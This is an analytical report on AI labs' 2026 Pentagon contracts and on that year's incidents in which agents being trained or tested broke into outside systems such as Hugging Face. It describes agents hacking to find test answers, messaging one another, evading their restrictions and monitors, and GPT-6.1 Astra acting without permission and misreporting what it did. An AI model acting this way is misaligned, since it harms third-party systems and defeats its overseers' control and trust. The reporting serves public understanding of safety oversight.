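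The contract language is weaker than the three promises. It lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, except to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. The Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. The clause gives OpenAI a right to complain if the military breaks its own rules, but it doesn't forbid any weapon that those rules allow. The limit on high-stakes decisions also applies only where existing rules already require human approval.

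OpenAI says the Pentagon can't get around these limits by changing the rules, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. It dates Directive 3000.09 to January 2023, but in a sentence about testing weapons before use. The sentence about human control has no date, so a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it refers to whatever policy is in force at the time.

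The technical limits add more protection than the legal ones. OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, with the company's own safety software, and OpenAI will not install them on "edge" devices such as the computer inside a drone. That should prevent the military from building a drone that carries an OpenAI model and searches for targets on its own after losing contact with its base, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for another system to attack.

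OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and says that its security-cleared staff will be involved in the work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contract papers that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Under the February amendment, OpenAI's engineers help government employees install and use the system, and may work alongside the commands that run military operations. OpenAI promises to involve safety researchers too, but an engineer whose job is to make a product useful to a commander is in an awkward position to object to how the commander uses it.

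### Why OpenAI amended the agreement

The first version of OpenAI's contract drew widespread criticism, and within days Sam Altman said that OpenAI was working with the Pentagon on additions, The Intercept (2026) reported. Critics found it suspicious that Hegseth had granted OpenAI what he had just refused Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* records speculation that the safeguards must be weaker than Anthropic's, or even toothless. Amodei called the contract "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*.

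On 2 March OpenAI published new language barring the Pentagon from intentionally using the company's system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal data that the government has bought. OpenAI added that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

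That last assurance may cover less than it seems to. The journalist Jack Poulson reported that OpenAI has a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations on computer networks. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, but its commander has traditionally also led the NSA.

### A search through bought data

The amendment matters most for commercial data. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that American authorities can legally buy information from data brokers. If they use AI to analyse enough of it, he said, this may amount to mass surveillance that current law does not restrict.

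Suppose a military counter-intelligence unit buys a year of location records, without owners' names, for millions of mobile phones in the United States. It asks an OpenAI model to find phones that had been at both a naval base and a foreign consulate.

The February text would probably have allowed the unit to go ahead, because it ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The unit could have argued that a search with a defined foreign intelligence purpose is constrained, and that records anyone can buy are not private.

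The March text makes this harder, but the unit could still make two arguments. One is that records without names are not "personal or identifiable", although a phone located at the same address every night is easy to link to a person. The other is that the unit is looking for foreign agents and collects Americans' data only incidentally, so it isn't "intentionally" watching them. Warren asked Hegseth in her letter whether the contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance", and it is unclear from the published language whether they do.

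Now suppose the model picks out 40 phones, and the analyst, who knows that most of the owners are American, asks it to work out where they live. That is deliberate tracking with bought data, and on the most natural reading the March text forbids it even though the law may not. The amendment therefore appears to add a limit to existing law. A lawyer could argue from its opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", that the clause bans only what the law already bans, but this reading seems weak because it would leave the explicit mention of bought data with little purpose. However, the limit clearly applies only after the model has already searched the movements of millions of Americans.

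The published language also doesn't name anyone to settle such a disagreement. The Pentagon would make the first judgement, because its analysts choose what to ask. OpenAI could block the request with its classifiers or end the contract over a breach. But the classifiers would first have to detect the problem, and a table of coordinates may not show who bought it or whose phones the coordinates came from.

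Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI says it can update its safeguards while the military is using its models. The Pentagon thus accepted more continuing control from OpenAI than Anthropic had, which makes it harder to believe that a supplier's technical control was the Pentagon's main objection to Anthropic. But if OpenAI used its strongest safeguard and blocked a lawful request, it would risk the treatment Anthropic received, because the D.C. Circuit's reasoning about Anthropic would apply to any supplier whose model refuses a task the military needs.

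### A disputed clause on refusals

The Intercept's lawsuit also produced a contract document under which OpenAI would supply "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. If OpenAI accepted that clause, doing so would be hard to reconcile with its public assurance that it was not giving the Pentagon models with their "guardrails off".

OpenAI says it rejected the wording, that the Pentagon agreed to remove it, and that the document was an early draft. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) explains why this was hard to confirm. The request had excluded drafts, and the document was not marked as one. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed it was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not final. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no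 active contract with OpenAI.

OpenAI is probably telling the truth. Two parties with access to the final contract now agree that the clause isn't there, and a false denial would be risky during a court case. If so, the episode counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company used a negotiation to protect a safeguard. But the February amendment has a section under the same heading, on testing and refining Mission Models, and the Pentagon blacked out all of its text. The government had promised the correct version of the earlier document without giving a date.

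A military analyst has legitimate questions about explosives that ChatGPT should not answer for the public, so a low refusal rate is not necessarily reckless. Whether it is depends on which refusals OpenAI removed, and the redactions cover that information.

### Google's pledge and its employees

Google once refused this kind of work. In 2018 it was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for use in choosing targets. More than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June it published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that broke international norms.

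Google removed those exclusions in February 2025 and promised human oversight and respect for international law instead. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google signed the classified agreement more than a year later, so signing broke no published commitment on weapons. Like Anthropic with its promise to pause, Google had rewritten its commitment before keeping it would have required a large sacrifice.

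On 27 April 2026 more than 560 Google employees published an open letter urging Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, to refuse classified military work. News of Google's deal with the Pentagon broke hours later, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The letter drew more than 600 signatures in all, including those of more than 20 directors and vice presidents. The employees argued that because the work was secret, harmful uses could occur without their knowledge.

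Google's management did not give in to the employee protest. A spokesperson said the company was proud to join a "broad consortium" of firms supporting national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). Google also said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Fortune (2026) contrasted this response with Google's reversal in 2018. The protest was much smaller this time, although Google had more employees. Rivals had also already signed, so staff could no longer hope that a refusal by Google would keep frontier models out of classified systems.

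Google has not published its terms, and outsiders know of them mostly through anonymous sources who spoke to the news site The Information. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides reportedly agreed that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google has no veto over how the government uses them. The wording on oversight adds little to the Pentagon's existing policy on weapons. It is also worrying because it could be read as allowing mass surveillance of Americans as long as a human supervises it.

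Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI kept discretion over its own. If these reports are accurate, Google gave up the technical safeguard that makes OpenAI's agreement more than a restatement of the law.

Google has turned down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg. The decision could have cost Google some money, and it suggests that people inside the company can still stop a project. But the public learned of it only two months later, from the press. Under the 2018 pledge, employees could have demanded the withdrawal as something Google had promised them, whereas now it depends on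 the reviewers' judgment in each case.

### xAI inside SpaceX

xAI appears to have accepted the Pentagon's term without announcing any limits of its own. It also had less of a safety record to protect. In the August 2025 version of its *Risk Management Framework*, the company set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, such as those about making biological or chemical weapons, and had to lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Numbers make these promises easier to check than most of Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The second is also remarkably lenient, since a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would pass.

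xAI has published safety reports late. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card and published one about six weeks later. In between, the Pentagon announced xAI's $200 million contract, so the public could not have compared the company's safety results with the military's decision. The day before the release, an earlier version of Grok had posted praise of Hitler on X. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, xAI received a D, well below Anthropic and OpenAI.

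xAI belongs to SpaceX, which launches military and spy satellites. In April 2025 the Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 launches worth about $5.9 billion. If xAI had refused the any-lawful-use term and Hegseth had responded as he did to Anthropic, a dispute over a contract worth at most $200 million could have endangered a business many times larger. Punishing SpaceX would also have hurt the government, which relies on it to reach orbit. In principle, this gave xAI more bargaining power than any other lab, but there is no public sign that it used that power to obtain limits on Grok.

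### Whether public shareholders made a difference

Alphabet had public shareholders when Google made its weapons pledge in 2018, withdrew it in 2025 and signed the classified agreement in 2026, so being publicly listed does not explain these decisions. Google's employees changed its policy in 2018, and competition and a different political climate are more plausible reasons for the later changes.

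Alphabet's investors have little power to make the company change its military AI work. They can propose, for example, a report on military uses of AI, but such votes are normally advisory. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also hold about half of all votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so a proposal they oppose has almost no chance of passing. Strong support from other shareholders could still embarrass the directors, so the result without the founders' shares is more informative than the official total.

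Financial reporting is unlikely to reveal much either. If the Pentagon paid Google the full $200 million in a single year, that would be less than 0.1 per cent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion. It is hard to call so small a sum financially material, though an ethical scandal about the work might be material. At SpaceX, xAI accepted the Pentagon's term about four months before the June listing, so pressure from public shareholders cannot have been the cause. Military work was already central to the company when those shareholders bought in, and they are unlikely to object to more of it.

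### Does taking part give a lab influence?

OpenAI argues that a lab can do more good by taking part in defence work. It says it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the labs, asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and opposed Anthropic's designation. The March amendment is the best public evidence for this view, because a lab that had walked away could not have negotiated it. Amodei had objected that existing law leaves room for mass surveillance through commercial data, and OpenAI obtained a clause on that subject within three days of announcing its deal.

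The opposing argument is that a supplier's leverage comes mainly from being able to withhold something the customer can't get elsewhere. Anthropic lost much of that leverage when xAI signed. Michael later told CNBC that when one partner would not work on the Pentagon's terms, "we went out and made sure that we had multiple different providers". Warren cites a press report that defence officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. On 31 August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By September it was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

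The order of events suggests that both arguments are partly right. OpenAI won its clause when the Pentagon had just cut off its established supplier and needed a replacement the public would tolerate, so Anthropic's refusal may have strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position. Google signed two months later, when the Pentagon had more choice, and reportedly accepted looser terms. Each new supplier may weaken the next one's position, although Google may simply have asked for less.

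A lab also has to know how the military uses its model before it can influence that use. Biddle reports that US Central Command used Claude to identify targets in Iran, and that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren, he said he did not know. OpenAI should know more about how its models are used because of its cloud system and cleared staff. Google's reported terms give it no veto even if it learns of a use it dislikes.

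The full contracts would help decide between the two readings, particularly if they showed what each lab asked for and didn't get. A record of the requests OpenAI's classifiers blocked would be better evidence, if it also showed how the Pentagon responded and whether OpenAI then loosened the classifiers. One documented case of a lab stopping a lawful use it had promised to prevent, and keeping its contract, would be stronger evidence than any published principle.

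Nearly all of the terms are secret. Biddle found that the Pentagon had blacked out every word under the heading "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment. When he wrote in September, it had not yet released Google's and xAI's documents on classified use. Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had not given Congress the terms either, and asked whether it had offered other companies narrower language than it offered Anthropic.

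Congress could make some of these limits binding on every supplier, so that each lab would not have to negotiate them alone. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but it is still unclear which uses that would include. When Google signed in April, Axios judged that Congress was far from passing any such law.

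## The 2026 agent incidents, the training pauses and the withheld OpenAI model

Between July and September 2026, the leading labs disclosed that AI agents they were training or testing had got into computers they had no permission to use. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. These incidents tested the labs in a way the Pentagon dispute had not, because the obvious precaution was to stop training or testing the models, which would slow a lab in its race with rivals.

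In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's agents had also broken into an Australian government health data portal in June, according to Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese. At Anthropic, three Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests that staff wrongly believed were cut off from the internet. Google and Meta later found that their agents had also broken out of test environments, the Hindustan Times reported.

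The same report cites a Reuters count of more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI in two months. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### When the labs knew and when they told

| Case | When it happened | When the lab knew | When it told the victim | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
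|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | From 11 July | Early signs in late May; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the Australian portal | June | No date given | No date given | September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
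| OpenAI and an outside chatbot | 20 September | The same day | No date given | 25 September | OpenAI |
| Google (owned by Alphabet) | No date given | After 21 July | No date given | By late September | Apparently Google |
| Meta | No date given | After 21 July | No date given | By late September | Apparently Meta |

Of the companies in the table, only Alphabet and Meta already had public shareholders. A listed company has to report a security incident to investors only if it is material, and an escape that did little damage may not be, so those shareholders were not guaranteed a detailed account.

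OpenAI was slow to connect itself to the Hugging Face attack, though it announced its part one day after doing so. It admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They had the affected system rebuilt and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they already had been.

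The public heard about the missed warnings on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's first announcement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several of them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warnings of May and June were outside that period, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of them.

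Anthropic did better at disclosing its incidents than at detecting them. It took about three months to notice the earliest, which happened in April. After OpenAI's announcement, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found all three cases within two days, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Neither of the two organisations it could reach at first had noticed a break-in. Anthropic could therefore have tried to keep the incidents secret, although Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests, would have had to keep quiet too. Two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident involving OpenAI's models.

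The Australian case reflects worse on OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, rather than the company, disclosed the June break-in to the public in September. OpenAI may have told Australia privately first, which could be how Albanese knew. But the company had been reviewing its agents' activity since July, and it apologised publicly only after he spoke.

### What OpenAI stopped, and the cost

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored limited code execution, then decided one by one which workloads could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era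 of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

The attack was only one reason for these delays. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, so OpenAI seems to have followed its own policy. It acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level.

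OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a trivial sum for a company raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but the estimate excludes the cost of the delay.

The new monitoring may be a bigger burden in the long run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring needs about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use. If it runs agents on 10,000 chips, it needs roughly another 2,000 to monitor them. As long as the monitoring continues, those 2,000 chips can't be used to run experiments or serve customers.

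During the August pause, OpenAI continued its work on customer products and its smaller training runs. In mid-August, while the largest run was still on hold, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Most researchers clearly had plenty to do, but many small experiments cannot replace one very large run, so OpenAI may still have lost important time.

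OpenAI paused training again in September. On the 20th, a research model that was supposed to be offline reached the internet during training and queried a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI may have put this alert in a lower category, but if it did not, staff missed the 30-minute deadline by a wide margin.

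The company then stopped all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models and decided never to resume training the model that had escaped. This pause was broader than the one in August but lasted only 11 days. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems. The agents found ways to escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before restarting on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

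OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks the public knew about the pause but not the restart. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that they had not verified the repairs.

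### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review and found signs of trouble. It restarted the internal evaluations fairly quickly and the external ones by the end of August. It also paused reinforcement learning for several weeks in the environments (sets of practice tasks with their own tools and scoring) that it considered riskier. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the changes, but some environments were still paused pending a manual check or better monitoring.

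Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that the public first learned of the training pause from that post, a month after Anthropic had disclosed the break-ins. Anthropic did not estimate the cost. Its prospectus later mentioned a pause in training a flagship model, but it is unclear whether this was the same pause.

Halting evaluations is an odd sacrifice because evaluations are safety research, and while they are stopped, a lab learns less about what its next model can do. A long halt would still hurt the business if the lab refused to release untested models, but Anthropic's halt was too short to show whether Anthropic would do that.

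Anthropic was adding training environments faster than it could check them, and some rewarded models for cheating. In April, before anyone outside knew of a problem, it paused all changes to the environments used in its main training runs for about a month and found faults in more than 10 per cent of them. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. By early summer, most of the teams involved had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

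The April effort took working time that Anthropic could have spent on products, and no outside scandal had forced it to act. Anthropic's motives were partly commercial, though. It had just developed Mythos, which well-funded attackers might want to steal, and training environments that reward cheating also produce worse products. Outsiders learned of the effort only in August, when Anthropic needed to show that it took security seriously. The effort also largely overlooked the tests that outside firms were running, where the break-ins occurred.

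### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and did not always report accurately what it had done.

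Saachi Jain told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had faced a choice between making the model persist with difficult tasks and making sure it stayed within its instructions. An agent that gives up easily is annoying, but if it never gives up, it may use tools or accounts without permission. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they kept working on tests they could not solve honestly.

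Withholding the model is stronger evidence of restraint than the training pauses. OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own safety tests, and no regulator is known to have demanded that. The decision could also help rivals such as Anthropic, which had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Mowshowitz judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available until OpenAI's next release.

But the delay was short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October the earlier model would have appeared, and could still buy GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. GPT-6.1's faults would also have bothered business customers, who need to know what an agent has done with their files and accounts.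 The decision shows that OpenAI would delay a product over faults that customers would notice, but it is weaker evidence that the company would do so over a danger they would never see.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether GPT-6.2 meets the standard that GPT-6.1 failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page headed "Blocker Deception" (a blocker is an obstacle to finishing a task), so the company did examine something close to the earlier fault. But Jain spoke only of a "bar" that GPT-6.1 had not met, and OpenAI sets that bar.

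### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had been less hesitant about GPT-6 Astra. It began rolling Astra out on 3 September, two days after announcing that the model was its first to reach the Critical level for cyber risk. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

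The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if it believes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why it thought they did. The company had also spent several weeks on the safeguards, so the decision took longer than two days.

OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse requests for help with attacks. In tests designed to get round these refusals, it refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still succeeded, so OpenAI added programs to detect signs of misuse and set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

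Other safeguards were meant to protect people from Astra itself. Monitoring software checks its reasoning and actions and can stop a task that appears unauthorised. OpenAI also gave Astra the hardest problems from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack and placed tempting targets nearby. Astra went after those targets in none of the tests, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol running without the usual product safeguards.

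OpenAI argued that the safeguards customers already had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the agents responsible were running without them. That is plausible, and it means a released model can be safer than the same model inside the lab. It also helps explain how OpenAI could sensibly pause some training and still sell Astra.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, Mint reported. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. Both findings could be accurate because they come from different tests, but a perfect score on OpenAI's test did not mean that Astra would behave well everywhere. Anthropic's audits before release also missed problems. In a September follow-up on its own incidents, the company wrote that they "did not warn us that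 misalignment of this severity was present".

OpenAI promised to publish full details in the system card at launch, so independent experts could not examine the complete case, or object to it, before customers had the model. OpenAI restricted Astra and spent time making it safer, but it alone decided that these measures were enough.

### Calls for a slower industry

Some people inside the labs wanted the whole industry to slow down. In July, employees signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. According to Anthropic, the signatories included some of its senior leaders and many of its staff. At the end of August, the company said the world would benefit from "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". The word "lawful" matters because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law.

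Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies, and international cooperation. The Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, reported that he promised to slow work on the most advanced models. But the only one of the three steps that Anthropic committed to take without waiting for others was admitting evaluators.

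The draft prospectus seen by Reuters later that month described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as "inherent to remaining at the frontier", and said new models drive customers' use and therefore revenue. This fits the condition Mowshowitz found in the October filing, that the whole industry must slow down together. That condition is hard to reconcile with the essay, at least as Bloomberg described it.

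Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call. Altman said even a 10 per cent risk of AI causing human extinction by the end of the decade was unacceptable, and gave safety as a reason for not listing OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's representatives told reporters they had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google. In September OpenAI promised to respond to any unacceptable safety risk, "including by slowing or stopping" development or deployment. Unlike Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, this one doesn't depend on what competitors do. But OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable, and its framework still lets it relax some safeguards if a rival is less careful.

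Companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $600 billion in market value on 14 and 15 September, as traders worried that slower AI development would mean less spending on chips. Shares recovered partly because Amodei and Altman stressed that slowing development would not mean investing less. A lab could keep that promise and still slow down, for example by moving chips to safety research. Still, both men were soon reassuring investors about spending, in response to the kind of pressure critics had expected shareholders to exert.

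Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, said that the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors and could help the largest labs shut out smaller rivals. Sceptics could also point to Anthropic's own releases, which its call for a slower industry had not yet slowed. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Sonnet 5.5 six days after that. Neither launch broke any promise in the essay as Anthropic interpreted it, and neither model is known to have been unsafe.

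### Did safety outweigh revenue?

Financial self-interest can explain much of what the labs did in July. OpenAI's agents had attacked the company's own network as well as Hugging Face's, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Almost any company would stop some work then, if only to protect its property. Carrying on unchanged would also have increased a lab's legal risk. Before July, a lab might have claimed not to know that its agents were breaking into other people's systems, but after that a new victim could have told a court that the lab knew and did nothing. By September, OpenAI was also facing official investigations.

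The order of events also suggests that public exposure influenced when the labs acted. An OpenAI team saw agents getting round their restrictions in late May, but the company paused training only after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. This looks more like a failure to pass on information than a deliberate choice of speed over safety, since the managers handling the July outage apparently did not know what the team had seen. The result is still the same for anyone relying on a lab to stop when it sees danger. Anthropic halted its evaluations within hours of finding its own problem, before any outsider had accused it of one, but it was looking only because a rival had been caught.

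Some decisions went beyond what security repairs or lawyers required. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models would behave as intended, a stricter condition than fixing the servers. It abandoned the model that escaped in September, although that model had done far less damage than the agents in July. Anthropic's month-long freeze in April came before there was any exposure to respond to. GPT-6.1 Astra was a nearly finished product OpenAI could have sold.

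Both labs will probably give up several weeks when their own tests or monitors show a concrete fault. That matters, and neither company's critics could have been sure of it a year earlier. But it is far from proof that the labs put safety ahead of revenue whenever the two conflict. Neither lab is known to have withdrawn a model already on sale or to have let a rival take a lasting lead. Customers kept their existing products throughout, and both companies released new models in the same season.

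The public also has to take most of this on trust. Hugging Face could confirm that it had been attacked, but no outsider has published a check of how much training OpenAI or Anthropic stopped, or what they would otherwise have done with the time. Both companies announced their summer training pauses only after most or all of the work had restarted.

The longest pauses the labs have disclosed lasted little more than a month. The protections Anthropic once promised to wait for, such as security against the best government hackers, could take far longer to build. During a wait that long, a lab would still be paying for most of its computing power, even with no new model to sell.

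## Anthropic's growth and computing contracts: what a delay would cost

Anthropic orders most of its computing power long before it knows how much its customers will need. Most customers pay for each use of Claude, so they can cut their spending at any time. In 2025, about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue came from usage fees and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

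This arrangement is very profitable while demand grows. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It was using capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier. If revenue had halved, it would still have owed its suppliers almost as much.

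Ordering too little computing power is also expensive. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* reports that Amodei has described Anthropic's future computing needs as a "cone of uncertainty" so wide that it is hard to avoid a mistake. When Claude Code, its programming tool, became popular, Anthropic ran short of chips, limited free use and raised some prices. In the third quarter of 2026, it took on $5 billion of capacity through short-term contracts, which cost far more than long ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that the company blamed these contracts for much of its operating loss that quarter.

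### What the amended prospectus disclosed

Anthropic filed an amended prospectus on 2 November. The Tech Portal reported that the company had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months.

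Anthropic's revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter, compared with 144 per cent in the second, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026). Few companies have ever grown by 47 per cent in three months, but Anthropic needs to grow much more to pay for the computing it has ordered. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest contracts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything, which is about one and a half times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

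Anthropic's net loss is a poor guide to its financial health. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), the company lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of this came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it might have to issue, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company.

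### Why earlier reports gave smaller totals

| Commitments | Date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| $54.6 billion | End of 2025 | Hosting and computing contracts that Anthropic could not cancel |
| At least $518 billion | 29 September 2026 | Expected spending with six partners, from a confidential draft |
| $542–567 billion | October 2026 | Earlier agreements plus capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 |
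| Up to $807 billion | 26 October 2026 | Outside estimates combining minimums, maximums and conditional deals |
| About $895.4 billion | 2 November 2026 | Anthropic's own total of purchases and leases as of 30 September |

Some of the increase is real, because Anthropic kept signing contracts. Between the September draft and the October filing, its maximum spending with SpaceX rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion, and its minimum spending with Microsoft rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion.

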